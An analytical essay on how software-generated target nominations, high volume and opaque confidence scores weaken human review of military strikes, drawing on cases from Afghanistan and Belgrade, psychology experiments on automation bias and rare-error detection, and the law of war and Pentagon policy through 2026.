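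Emptywheel's *Killing Democracy with Bad Intelligence* (2011), a blog post, reproduces the parts of Clark's report that trace the identification. It began when information from a detainee in US custody led the special forces unit to identify one of the detainee's relatives as Amin. Analysts mapped a network of phones around Amin. He had called a number in Kabul, and they came to believe that its SIM card had passed to him. The man using that phone called himself Zabet Amanullah, which the analysts took to be Amin's alias.

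That last step, treating the name as false, caused much of the error. A caller who gives a different name from the suspect's would ordinarily seem to be a different person, but once the analysts had dismissed the name, every call in which Amanullah introduced himself fitted their theory. A biographical check could have exposed the mistake, because Amanullah was well known in the province and had appeared in local media during the campaign. According to Clark, nobody made one. When she pressed the special forces officers about the real Amanullah, they answered that they were not tracking a name but "targeting the telephones".

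The military disagreed. ISAF Joint Command's *Assessment of civilian casualties in Takhar complete* (2010) reports that a team from the NATO-led force and two Afghan ministries determined that Amin was in the vehicle, along with a Taliban commander and armed passengers. The team reviewed the aircraft's video and saw no campaign material on the outside of the car. It could not rule out civilian casualties, but the Italian general who led it called the strike "selective, surgical and legitimate". The special forces officers told Clark that technical evidence proved irrefutably that the two men were the same person. The command still held that view after her report appeared, according to a reply from her organisation reproduced in Foust's *Pretty Unreal* (2011).

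Outsiders haven't seen the intercepts, so they can't test this claim directly, but Clark's evidence is strong. She drew on dozens of witnesses and survivors, documents about both men's lives, and interviews with the unit's own officers. A researcher also found Amin alive in Pakistan and interviewed him. Amin said he had spoken to Amanullah by phone about two days before the strike. Even if his account is unreliable, the interview is strong evidence that he did not die in the car.

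The official assessment had the same main weakness as the Belgrade review. The team could confirm that the aircraft had hit the vehicle that intelligence had been following, which was never in dispute. But it needed evidence of the man's identity that did not depend on the phone, and its published statement contains none. The general asked why an election official or candidate was travelling "with a known terrorist", treating a sign that the identification might be wrong as a question about the passenger's behaviour.

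The other people in the convoy got less scrutiny than Amanullah. Clark says the military assumed they were his fighters. The Long War Journal's *‘Taliban military commissioner’ captured in Afghan north* (2010) reported the NATO force's early claim that the strike had killed Amin and between eight and twelve bodyguards. Clark counted ten dead civilians, while Frontline's *A "Kill/Capture" Mission Challenged* (2011) says independent investigators found eight dead, all civilians. Habib Rahman, a relative of several victims, later brought a case in London over alleged British police involvement in the target list. In November 2013 a judge refused to let the case proceed, so there was no hearing that might have examined the list.

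### What the Haymaker figures show

Takhar was a single strike that became well known because it went wrong. Figures are available for a whole campaign, Operation Haymaker, a US effort to kill or capture particular militants in north-eastern Afghanistan. An unnamed member of the intelligence community gave The Intercept secret slides about the campaign. The US special operations command in Afghanistan declined to comment because the campaign was still classified.

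During five months of 2012, Haymaker forces carried out 27 raids on the ground and 27 airstrikes:

| | Raids | Airstrikes |
|---|---|---|
| Missions | 27 | 27 |
| People captured | 61 | none listed |
| People killed | 2 | 155 |
| Intended targets captured or killed ("jackpots") | 13 | 19 |
| Success rate on the slide | 48% | 70% |

It is unclear whether the 155 deaths include the 19 intended targets. If they do, 136 of the 155 people killed, or 88 per cent, were not intended targets. If the 19 are additional, the proportion is 89 per cent. Over 14 months, the airstrikes killed 219 people. The article gives the number of intended targets among them as "no more than 35" in one place and "at least 35" in another.

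The slides don't establish how many of the dead were civilians, though critics often read these figures as showing that nine in ten were. A Taliban commander may travel with armed men who are also lawful targets, and the source thought the unnamed dead were more likely to be groups of men or teenage boys than women and children. The military recorded them all as "enemy killed in action", which the source said was the default label unless evidence proved otherwise. That default is close to the rule of thumb that Caputo described in Vietnam, and it makes it impossible to work out from the label how many were fighters.

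The figures are also of little use for judging whether the intended targets were the right people. A "jackpot" means only that the force got someone on the list, whether or not he belonged there. If nobody had challenged the analysts' identification at Takhar, that strike would presumably have counted as a jackpot. The published figures leave out requests that reviewers refused, so they can't be used to work out what share of errors reviewers caught.

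The slides show that the campaign measured success by dividing the number of intended targets by the number of missions. An airstrike that killed only its target therefore scored the same as one that also killed ten other people. Airstrikes scored higher than raids on this measure, although raids killed two people and yielded 61 prisoners. A reviewer using this measure had much more reason to reject a strike that might miss its target than one that would hit a crowd. The military itself assessed that the strikes had killed one al-Qaeda target a year and had only a marginal effect on the group's safe haven.

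### Incentives or tools

None of the accounts above involves a machine-learning system, and they support the view that incentives make review a formality. In Vietnam, the people who reported the dead gained from a higher count. In Afghanistan, the measure of success left out bystanders, and the default label made mistakes hard to find. If a commander rewards approvals and nobody is penalized for wrong ones, a reviewer has little reason to refuse a nomination, whether it comes from an analyst or a program. Reported Israeli target quotas and Ukraine's points for confirmed hits are more recent incentives of this kind.

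Incentives only partly explain these failures. They explain Phoenix best, Afghanistan less well and Belgrade worst. The Belgrade reviewers had weeks, no quota of their own and strong reasons to avoid bombing an embassy. They failed because their checks relied on bad data and missed the original mistake about the address, which removing the pressure for targets would not have corrected. The 2026 strike on Minab, in Iran, raises similar questions about data. These cases are also a skewed sample, since all of them are known because something went wrong, and strikes that reviewers stopped seldom become public.

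On the other side is the argument that human labour limited the damage. In Afghanistan, analysts had to map each network of phones, and Haymaker's 27 airstrikes in five months amount to little more than one a week. Few wrong nominations could get through because staff produced few nominations at all. With p and c again standing for the share correct before review and the catch rate, the expected number of wrong approvals among N nominations is

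N × (1 − p) × (1 − c)

Suppose staff produce 100 target nominations a month, 90 per cent of them correct, and a reviewer catches one in ten of the wrong ones. Nine wrong nominations go forward each month. If software raises the number of nominations to 2,000 at the same accuracy, 180 wrong ones go forward, although the reviewer is no more careless than before. Incentives may explain why the catch rate is low, but the increase in wrong nominations going forward comes from the higher volume that the software produces.

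The Phoenix programme is a difficult case for this argument, because its managers could ask for 1,800 people a month without targeting software. Informers could supply names quickly if nobody examined the evidence closely. People are slow to produce targets only when they do the work properly. Software adds the ability to produce complete-looking folders at that speed, with far fewer staff who might object.

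Slow production also gives people outside the process time to notice a mistake. The officer who doubted the Belgrade target remembered a location he had seen years before. He had three days between his first call and the attack, but still failed to stop it. If the target had gone from nomination to strike in an afternoon, he would probably never have heard of it.

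## How volume and opaque scores weaken each review

When a staff receives more nominations without gaining more reviewers, each nomination gets less time. The average is easy to work out:

time per nomination = reviewers × working seconds per reviewer ÷ nominations

If the software's accuracy and the share of errors that reviewers catch stay the same, wrong approvals rise in proportion to the number of nominations. But reviewers hurried by higher volume may catch a smaller share of errors, in which case wrong approvals rise faster than nominations.

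### From six minutes to one

In an invented example, 12 reviewers each work an eight-hour shift, which gives them a combined 345,600 seconds a day. On quiet and busy days alike, 90 per cent of the software's nominations are correct. The reviewers catch 60 per cent of the wrong nominations on a quiet day, but only 20 per cent on a busy one.

| | Quiet day | Busy day |
|---|---|---|
| Nominations | 1,000 | 5,000 |
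| Time for each | 346 seconds | 69 seconds |
| Wrong nominations | 100 | 500 |
| Catch rate | 60% | 20% |
| Wrong approvals | 40 | 400 |
| Share of approved targets that are correct | 96% | 92% |

Five times as many nominations lead to ten times as many wrong approvals. If the reviewers had still caught 60 per cent of the mistakes, there would have been 200 wrong approvals instead of 400, so the lower catch rate accounts for half of them. To keep wrong approvals at 40, the reviewers would have to catch 92 per cent of the mistakes with a fifth of the time for each nomination.

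The last row assumes that reviewers approve every correct nomination. Its figure falls by only four percentage points, so a commander who watched that figure alone might think little had changed.

The actual times would be shorter, because these figures leave out breaks, handovers and waiting for video to load. They are also averages, and some checks take much longer than others. Checking that a building's coordinates match its folder may take seconds, while showing that it is not a rocket workshop may take an hour of looking through other footage. On the busy day, a reviewer who spends ten minutes on one doubtful nomination uses up the average time for nearly nine nominations. At the 20 seconds per review in one disputed account from Gaza, the same 12 people could review 17,280 nominations a day.

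Hiring 48 more reviewers would restore the six minutes, but the catch rate would recover only if reviewers missed mistakes because they lacked time. There are several other possible reasons.

### The effect of time pressure

Time limits make people rely more on software, but the measured effects are smaller than the drop in the invented example. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimates. Half of the images in each round had a time limit. The AI improved the experts' performance overall, but after seeing its advice they abandoned correct estimates for wrong ones at a rate of about 7 per cent.

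The time limit did not make this happen more often, but it did make the resulting errors larger, and the experts relied on the AI more. An earlier paper from the same group, *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), measured that reliance on a scale from 0 (ignoring the advice) to 1 (adopting it completely). The average was 0.49 without a time limit and 0.55 with one.

Rosbach and colleagues cite one study that found time pressure increased dependence on automation and another that found the opposite. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) reports that time pressure made people worse at judging when to use AI advice and slightly lowered their accuracy. In the same experiment, participants who risked losing money spent 40 per cent longer on their first decision, but their use of the advice still got worse.

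None of these experiments cut the time from six minutes to one or gave people a queue of thousands. The fall from 60 to 20 per cent illustrates what could happen and is not an estimate for any real targeting staff.

### Why people miss rare mistakes

People are more likely to miss what they are looking for when it seldom appears, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. A targeting reviewer is looking for wrong nominations, and accurate software makes those rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the experiment that established the effect, in which people missed 7 per cent of targets when they appeared in half of the images, but 30 per cent when they appeared in one image in a hundred.

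Experts are susceptible too. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, inserted 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. About 1 per cent of the cases the radiologists saw in that period had cancer, and they missed 30 per cent of the inserted cancers. Six of the 14 radiologists later read all 100 cases in a laboratory, where half had cancer, and missed 12 per cent of the cancers. All six found seven of the 15 cancers missed at the hospital. The laboratory differed from the hospital in more than prevalence, so rarity may not explain the whole gap. But the radiologists did worse when they believed that real patients depended on them, so lack of motivation is an unlikely explanation.

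*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. It found that when the object people are searching for is rare, their ability to tell it from a harmless one hardly changes, but they want more evidence before they report it. Professionals were no less prone to this than novices. Similarly, a reviewer who has approved 99 sound nominations may see laundry on the balcony of a supposed workshop and decide that it isn't enough evidence to stop the hundredth.

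These figures may not apply directly to targeting. The effect was larger when participants learned after every image whether they had been right, and targeting reviewers rarely learn that. Caruso and colleagues also cite an experiment on matching unfamiliar faces, a task closer to verifying someone's identity, in which the effect appeared only with such feedback. Most of the pooled studies used targets that appeared 2 to 5 per cent of the time, so they are weaker evidence about software that is wrong once in ten nominations. The pooled results also show signs of publication bias, so the true effect may be smaller.

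More accurate software is still worth having. If the mammogram results carried over to 1,000 nominations, reviewers would stop 440 of the 500 mistakes made by a system that was wrong half the time, and approve the other 60. With a system that was wrong 1 per cent of the time, they would stop seven of the 10 mistakes and approve three. As the software improves, the safety of the process comes to depend almost entirely on the software, so an official who credits the human check for that safety is mistaken.

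Extra time may not help much with rare mistakes. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, forcing people to respond more slowly did not increase the number of rare targets they found. Inattention may be one reason. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10 or 50 per cent of trials, and concluded that people missed the rare ones mainly because their minds wandered. Hawley made a similar complaint about Patriot crews, who had to stay alert for an emergency that almost never came. A targeting reviewer is busier than a Patriot crew, but approving the four-hundredth similar folder of a shift may not hold their attention any better. The formula for time per nomination counts the last hour of a shift the same as the first, though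 a tired reviewer is unlikely to work as well.

### Starting from the machine's answer

A reviewer normally opens a folder already labelled "rocket workshop". People tend to give too much weight to the first information they receive and adjust too little when they see the rest, which psychologists call anchoring. In the pathology experiment, the AI's estimate influenced the experts' final answers almost as much as their own first estimates did, and slightly more under time pressure than without it. Giving weight to a good second opinion is reasonable, but people cannot easily stop doing so in the cases where the opinion is bad. Patterson and Kunar (2024) note in *The message matters* that software for finding cancers in mammograms helps readers when it is accurate, but that both missed cancers and false alarms increase when it fails.

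In Kunar (2022), *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, people who searched a mammogram before seeing the computer's marks missed fewer cancers overall than people who saw the marks and the image together, and they raised no more false alarms. *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search* describes earlier work in which people also over-relied on the computer's mark more when it appeared at the start.

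A targeting staff could copy this by asking one analyst to describe the building from the video before reading the software's label. That might be possible for at least some nominations if reviewers had six minutes for each, but a reviewer with 69 seconds would more likely read the label first and look for something that contradicted it.

Often the reviewer can't watch the video because the folder contains only a summary. The summary might say that men carried long metal tubes into the building on three evenings, while the footage might show that they were plumbers, or that the tubes were too blurred to identify. The person or program that wrote the summary has already answered the question the reviewer is supposed to ask. Extra time with the summary would help little, as was true in the Belgrade case.

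Checking every item can feel futile even when reviewers have the evidence at hand. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 exam answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check each one and found this ineffective and frustrating. The workshops were meant to gather ideas for better software, so they don't show how many grading errors the participants caught. But the participants were experts in the subject and had the students' answers and a model solution, which is more than a targeting reviewer with a summary has.

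### What a confidence score tells the reviewer

A confidence score could help a hurried reviewer decide which nominations deserve more time. To serve that purpose, it should be calibrated, meaning that it matches how often nominations with that score are right.

Suppose that 800 of a day's 1,000 nominations score 0.9 and the other 200 score 0.6. If the scores are calibrated, each group contains 80 wrong nominations. Mistakes are four times as common among the low scores, so it makes sense for a reviewer to spend most of the time on those. But if only 70 per cent of the nominations that score 0.9 are right, the high scores contain 240 mistakes, and a reviewer who still concentrates on the low scores will give little time to three quarters of the day's mistakes.

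Calibration alone does not make scores useful to reviewers, however. A program that is right 90 per cent of the time and gives every nomination a score of 0.9 is perfectly calibrated, but its scores cannot help reviewers choose what to check. Scores can also be accurate on average but badly wrong for some people, such as members of a family who share a phone. They may become inaccurate when circumstances change, for example when people flee their homes and swap phones.

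A single score also doesn't show which part of the reasoning is weak. Suppose the claim that a commander is in a certain house depends on three inferences: the phone is his, the phone is in the house, and he is a commander. If each is 90 per cent likely to be right, and they are independent, the chance that all three are right is only 73 per cent. A reviewer who sees "0.9" needs to know whether it describes one of these inferences or the whole claim. The Afghan request to kill Qari Munib also gave a "Confidence Level" without explaining it, though nothing in the leaked account suggests that an algorithm produced it.

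### Experiments on identifying aircraft

The largest experiment on military identification included here suggests that people are less deferential than the argument so far implies. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. They practised on five images with no time limit, then had either 10 or 7 seconds for each of ten images with features partly or wholly hidden. After most of their answers, they received advice and could change their minds. The survey described the adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in testing. The advice was randomly right or wrong.

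Participants changed 23 per cent of their answers after receiving advice. When the advice came from an AI, the estimated probability of a change was 20 per cent for people with the least background in AI, 25 per cent for those with somewhat more, and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute this to beginner's overconfidence, in which people who know a little about AI trust it more than people who know nothing or a lot. The pattern is plausible, but the differences are modest, and a changed answer is not necessarily a mistake. Participants had averaged only 2.65 correct answers on the five practice images, hardly better than guessing, so many had good reason to take advice.

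Kahn and colleagues used the same task in their West Point study, which compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. On the easier images, where participants could check the AI's advice against a guide to wing and tail shapes, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of trials, and the public in 9.0 per cent. Counting only trials in which the advice was wrong, and adjusting for differences between the groups, the figures were 8.3 and 18.2 per cent. The cadets were also better at the task, with 77 per cent of their practice answers right against 52 per cent for the public, but the gap in switching remained after the researchers allowed for this.

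Taken as a catch rate, the cadets' result would be about 92 per cent, enough to keep wrong approvals at 40 on the invented busy day. But the experiment lacked most of the conditions that weaken review. Participants saw the image itself, not a summary, and gave their own answer before they saw the advice. The advice was wrong about half the time, so mistakes were common. There were only ten images, and nobody died if an answer was wrong. The harder images, in which one feature was completely hidden, put participants closer to the position of a reviewer who can't check the evidence, but Kahn and colleagues left those images out of this comparison because participants couldn't verify the advice.

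The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the survey said the adviser had been extensively tested. Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of well-founded trust, and it is usually sensible to prefer a tested system. But in this experiment the advice was equally likely to be wrong under either description, so the label changed the cadets' decisions without giving them any information about the answer. A high confidence score that nobody has checked could have the same effect on a targeting staff.

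### Distrust of algorithms

Participants in the West Point study also appeared to show strong algorithm aversion. Cadets did not act on correct AI advice in 44.4 per cent of trials, and members of the public did not in 45.1 per cent, many times the rate at which either group followed wrong advice. If officers treat targeting software the same way, reviewers are more likely to reject good nominations than to approve bad ones, the opposite of the usual worry.

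The figure probably overstates distrust. It counts any answer that participants left unchanged after correct advice, and Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that this can't separate distrust of the system from confidence in one's first answer. The analysis covers 516 cadet trials, which is about the number of easier images that came with any AI advice. The count may therefore include many people whose first answer was right and who had no reason to change it.

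Other results are better evidence of aversion. In the nine-country survey, people who knew least about AI were less willing to follow it than people who knew a little. When the survey described the adviser as extensively tested, the public followed the human analyst more often than the algorithm. In targeting, such distrust may lead a reviewer to reject a correctly identified launcher that then fires on a town, or to waste an hour re-examining a sound nomination while weaker ones wait.

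Automation bias and algorithm aversion can exist in the same office, or in the same person on different days. Training that reduces one need not reduce the other, since the cadets followed wrong advice less than the public did but made no more use of correct advice. An organisation's procedures can also override both tendencies. Kahn and colleagues point out that an organisation may instruct staff to trust a system more than its accuracy warrants, as the Army did with its Patriot crews. Officers who follow such instructions will approve the same targets whether they are sceptical or credulous.

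### Whether explanations help

A bare score gives a reviewer little to examine, so developers often propose adding an explanation. Recent experiments suggest that this helps somewhat. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an explanation in ordinary language raised the odds of a correct decision by about 16 per cent, though the uncertainty range extended down to no effect. The gain was 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. Explanations did not measurably reduce how often people overruled the AI when it was wrong, but breaking its advice into more detailed parts did. This is a concern for target folders, because separate scores for the video, the phone and the address might look more open to inspection and still make reviewers less likely to object.

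The content of an explanation also affects whether people notice the AI's mistakes. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites earlier studies in which people believed long, plausible explanations without checking whether they were accurate or consistent, and so relied too much on the AI. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) describes research in which explanations of cause and effect helped people notice that an AI was wrong. In the same research, misleading visual cues were often more persuasive than mistakes in text, and people questioned the AI more when its text and visual cues conflicted. If an AI mistakes a truck for a launcher, a coloured box around the truck may therefore convince a reviewer more than a sentence that calls it a launcher.

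An explanation is most useful when it gives the reviewer something to check outside the system. For example, "This phone called three known commanders" is a good reason to suspect the phone's owner if the three really are commanders, which a reviewer with access to the records could check. A reviewer with 69 seconds has time to read the explanation but probably not to check the records.

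## What law and military rules require of the person who approves

A reviewer who approves a target without checking the records behind it has not necessarily broken the law. The main legal standard is in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty on the conduct of wars between states. It does not mention targeting software, but it places duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", which covers the commander who approves a strike and the staff who prepare it.

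### Verification, doubt and proportionality

Article 57 obliges these people to do everything feasible to verify that a target is a military objective. They must also take constant care to spare civilians, and must call off an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. *When Intelligence Fails*, Just Security's legal analysis of the Minab school strike, cites Article 52's definition of a military objective, which requires that destroying the object offer a military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". A building that was a rocket workshop last year may therefore be an unlawful target today.

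Under Article 50, an attacker must treat a person as a civilian if it is unclear whether they are one. Article 52 contains a similar presumption for houses, schools and other objects that normally have a civilian use. The default label in Operation Haymaker, "enemy killed in action", reflected the opposite presumption, although staff applied it to people who were already dead.

The rule of proportionality prohibits attacking even a genuine military target if the attacker expects the harm to civilians to be excessive compared with the military advantage. The person approving the strike applies this rule to the information in the target folder. If the folder describes a rocket workshop with eight people living next door, the commander weighs the advantage of destroying the rockets against the expected harm to those eight people. If the building is really a family home, destroying it has no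 military value, and the commander has made a sincere judgment based on false information.

### Which states the rules bind

More than 170 states have ratified the protocol, including Russia, Ukraine and most members of NATO. The United States and Iran signed but never ratified it, and Israel did neither. States that have not joined the protocol must still follow customary international law, the rules that states accept as binding through their practice. The United States and Israel accept that this law requires them to distinguish civilians from fighters, take feasible precautions and avoid excessive harm.

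Earlier editions of the Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* denied that customary international law contained a presumption of civilian status. Since July 2023, the manual has required commanders to presume that a person or object is protected unless the available information indicates otherwise. A software score is also information, so it could be argued that a score is enough to overcome the presumption.

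The Red Cross's study of customary law records Israel's view that field commanders must presume an object is civilian only when they see "significant" doubt. Israel's Supreme Court was stricter in a 2006 judgment on targeted killings. It held that the army needs thoroughly verified information about the identity and activities of a civilian suspected of taking part in hostilities before attacking that person. It also required an independent investigation after each such attack.

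### How sure a commander has to be

"Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances. When Britain ratified the protocol, it specified that the circumstances include "humanitarian and military considerations", and US definitions are similar. What is feasible depends on the available time, information and equipment, so the law requires less checking from a platoon under fire than from a headquarters that has a week to do it.

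Courts then ask whether the decision was reasonable given what the commander knew or could have found out. In 2003, the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal convicted Stanislav Galić, who commanded the Bosnian Serb forces besieging Sarajevo, and judged proportionality by what a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position, making reasonable use of the available information, could have expected. Lawyers disagree about honest mistakes. Just Security treats any attack directed at a civilian object as a violation on its face, but notes that for the United States, a reasonable, good-faith belief that the target was lawful is enough.

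No treaty specifies how certain an attacker must be that a target is lawful. In a 2019 article on uncertainty in targeting law, Michael Schmitt and Michael Schauss argued that no fixed level applies and that the certainty required depends partly on the value of the target and the circumstances of the attack. On their view, if a commander knows that a system's nominations are right nine times in ten, that might be enough to approve an attack on a missile launcher aimed at a city but not on a junior fighter at home.

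A committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing for the tribunal's prosecutor also wrote that a few failures do not necessarily make precautions inadequate if they work in a very high percentage of cases. It advised against holding senior leaders criminally responsible for the Chinese embassy bombing, because another agency had given them wrong information. But one wrong nomination in ten would be a much higher error rate than US officials claimed for that campaign.

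Natali Gbele, a doctoral researcher at LMU Munich, takes a stricter view in *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2026). She argues that commanders who use decision-support systems must verify the system's reliability as well as the target. She considers a human's presence insufficient if opaque or poorly tested software has filtered what that person sees. Human Rights Watch (2026) warns that states may come to substitute probabilistic outputs for legal assessment and so lower the standard of civilian protection.

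The stricter side has the better argument whenever a further check is possible. A system's good record can make it reasonable to believe that a building is a workshop, but Article 57 also requires doing everything feasible to verify it. If the staff have recent footage that would settle the matter and ten minutes to watch it, they must look, however accurate the system is on average. If no further check is possible, the system's record matters more, and the commander has to decide whether the remaining doubt is acceptable. The commander should then at least know where the figure of nine in ten came from, since a system tested on tanks in open country may do much worse with men in a crowded city.

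### Whether speed excuses a missing check

A staff that approves thousands of targets in a few days can truthfully say it had no time for more checks. Whether that is a legal excuse depends on why it had no time. Lawyers have argued about this most openly in the case of Gaza.

In *Expedient or Reckless?*, the war crimes researcher Christopher Elliott cited the Israeli Air Force's announcement that it had struck 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours of its October 2023 campaign, an average of 36 an hour. He estimated that perhaps ten military lawyers were on targeting duty at any time, and thought it implausible that they could have reviewed targets diligently at that rate. His figures are rough, and they are less damning than he suggests. If only one lawyer reviewed each target, each review could have lasted nearly 17 minutes. That might be enough for a rocket site that analysts had examined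 for years, but not for an unfamiliar house with a family inside.

Brian Cox, a former US military lawyer, replied in the comments that the law does not require a lawyer to review every file. He called this review a best practice when feasible, but said it isn't always possible in large-scale combat. He also objected to Elliott's reliance on anonymous sources. The Israeli academics Tal Mimran and Gal Dahan, whose defence Elliott summarises, deny that the army left out the checks. They say the software's output is a preliminary step, and that lawyers and senior intelligence officers then examine the recommendations and sometimes send them back.

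Cox is right that the lack of a legal review does not prove a violation, because intelligence officers may have verified the target properly. But his experience is good evidence for slowing down. He took part in thousands of reviews late in the war in Afghanistan, and says that several times his concerns stopped a strike that would undoubtedly have caused civilian casualties. A force that drops such reviews to move faster can expect some of those strikes to go ahead.

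The wording of Article 57 supports treating the choice of tempo as part of the duty, because it binds those who plan attacks, and they decide how many to launch in a day. The enemy sets the pace when a launcher is about to move or troops are under fire, but a commander who wants to hit a thousand fixed buildings on the first day has chosen the pace and needs a military reason for the hurry. Surprise could be one, since an enemy may empty its depots once bombing starts, but it is a much weaker reason for failing to check buildings that were on a list for years before the war. Just Security finds it difficult to reconcile "everything feasible" with using years-old data on a fixed site whose civilian use was visible in unclassified satellite images. No court appears to have ruled on how far a self-imposed tempo excuses a missing check.

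An approver who breaks these rules has not necessarily committed a crime. Under the Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court, which neither the United States nor Israel has joined, prosecutors would need to prove intent and knowledge. According to Just Security, even gross negligence would not be enough. The Galić judges accepted recklessness, which might cover an officer who approves targets knowing that nobody has verified them. For American personnel, a court-martial for dereliction of duty is more realistic, according to Just Security, because that offence requires only negligence.

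### Directive 3000.09 and software that fires nothing

The Pentagon's best-known rule on human judgment is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires developers to design autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Developers must also test these weapons in realistic conditions, give operators screens they can readily understand, and use data sources the relevant staff can audit. Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, but purely semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from that review.

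The policy does not define "appropriate". The Arms Control Association noted that the 2023 revision again left the phrase unexplained, and Human Rights Watch (2023) called this a missed opportunity. In a 2018 paper for UN talks, the US government defended the word as deliberately flexible, because no single level of judgment suits every weapon and situation. That flexibility is reasonable for a policy that covers both missile defence and drones, but it gives a reviewer with 69 seconds per target no basis for demanding five minutes. The requirement is also mainly about design, and a well-designed screen with a clear reject button is of little use to a reviewer who has no time to find reasons for rejecting a target.

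The directive may not cover decision-support systems at all. It excludes "systems that are not weapon systems", which seems to leave out software that recommends targets but does not fire weapons. But its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes weapon systems that point out possible targets to an operator or rank selected ones. A lawyer could argue that targeting software connected closely enough to a missile launcher is part of such a weapon.

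Most outside readers favour the narrower interpretation of the directive. In a letter to Lloyd Austin, then defence secretary, Brown, Booker, Warren and other members of Congress wrote that the definitions did not appear to include command systems or tactical decision aids. In 2026 a House committee proposed extending the directive to target selection and mission planning, which Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute called a "big change", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Under the narrower interpretation, the law of war and ordinary targeting doctrine still govern the person who approves the strike.

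### The changes of 2026

The Pentagon announced in a January 2026 strategy memo that it would become an "AI-first" fighting force, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth promised to "eliminate bureaucratic barriers". A strategy cannot change the law of war, but officers may infer from it that their superiors value speed, which affects how welcome a reviewer's objections are.

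In April the Joint Staff approved a new edition of its targeting doctrine, which it has not published. Bloomberg obtained the document, and NDTV carried its report as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A chapter on the future describes "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", whereas humans initiate them now. The doctrine also warns against over-reliance on AI and holds commanders responsible whatever tools they use. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the Pentagon's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. The reply is about present systems, so it does not contradict the chapter. But a human who only monitors approves an action by not objecting to it, much as Patriot crews did in automatic mode.

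President Trump then ordered an update of Directive 3000.09 within 90 days. His order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) of 5 June, calls for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and for rigorous testing and accountable commanders. A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked Hegseth how the new directive would prevent friendly fire caused by AI targeting recommendations. The deadline was 3 September, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon met it.

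Congress was also working to close this gap, and Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) describes the defence bills as they stood in July. The House bill would extend the directive to AI that supports, recommends or materially influences decisions on the use of force. The Senate bill would require training in how to question and override AI outputs. Neither bill addresses the pace of operations or specifies how much time and information a reviewer needs, so a staff could comply with both and still spend only a minute reviewing each target.

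The Pentagon also has softer guidelines on responsible AI from 2021. In October 2026, the Government Accountability Office, a congressional watchdog, published a survey of officials on ten of the department's more than 300 AI projects. According to KJZZ, four of the ten said their project's requirements did not align with the guidelines, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment. The sample was small and some projects were at an early stage, but the office that teaches the guidelines had filled only three of its ten posts.

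### The inspector general's review of May 2026

Since 2022 the Pentagon has had a programme for preventing, investigating and learning from civilian casualties, the Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan. The DoD Inspector General (2026) evaluated it in a report dated 13 May. The main finding, according to Stars and Stripes (2026), was that the department made progress until 2025 and has since been shutting down parts of the programme. Officials proposed major changes after February 2025, and funding ended although Hegseth had announced no decision on them. In May 2025 the Pentagon also asked Congress to repeal the legal requirement for this work, according to Army Times' *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program*.

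CIVIC, an organisation that works on civilian protection, went further than the inspector general, concluding in Just Security that the report shows the Pentagon violating its own policy and federal law. Members of the U.S. Senate (2026) wrote to Hegseth that he had reportedly removed civilian-harm specialists from target development teams and cut the team at Central Command, which ran the war with Iran, from ten people to one. The argument for cutting back is that the safeguards were developed in slower wars. David Deptula, a retired Air Force general, argues in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* that a targeting system built for counter-insurgency is unlikely to suit a war with China. He may be right about some of the procedures, but a faster war produces more strikes to investigate.

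The cuts also make it harder to learn about errors. The inspector general found that the military had stopped funding a database for tracking civilian harm. On the day the findings came out, the commander of the Iran war said that the United States had no means to corroborate reports of strikes on hospitals and schools, according to The Intercept (2026). Customary law requires states to investigate credible allegations of war crimes, which is hard to do without records or staff.

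The loss of investigations after strikes also weakens the legal defence of fast approval. A commander who relies on software because it is right nine times in ten needs evidence for that figure, and nobody will count the errors without those investigations.

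## Reported practice in Gaza

The most detailed public testimony about approving targets recommended by software comes from Israeli intelligence officers who served in the war in Gaza. The officers spoke anonymously, and the Israeli military (the IDF) disputes much of what they described. On 7 October 2023, Hamas-led fighters killed around 1,200 people in southern Israel and abducted about 240. Israel responded with a bombing campaign that struck targets faster than its analysts could find new ones by hand.

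### The Gospel, Lavender and "Where's Daddy?"
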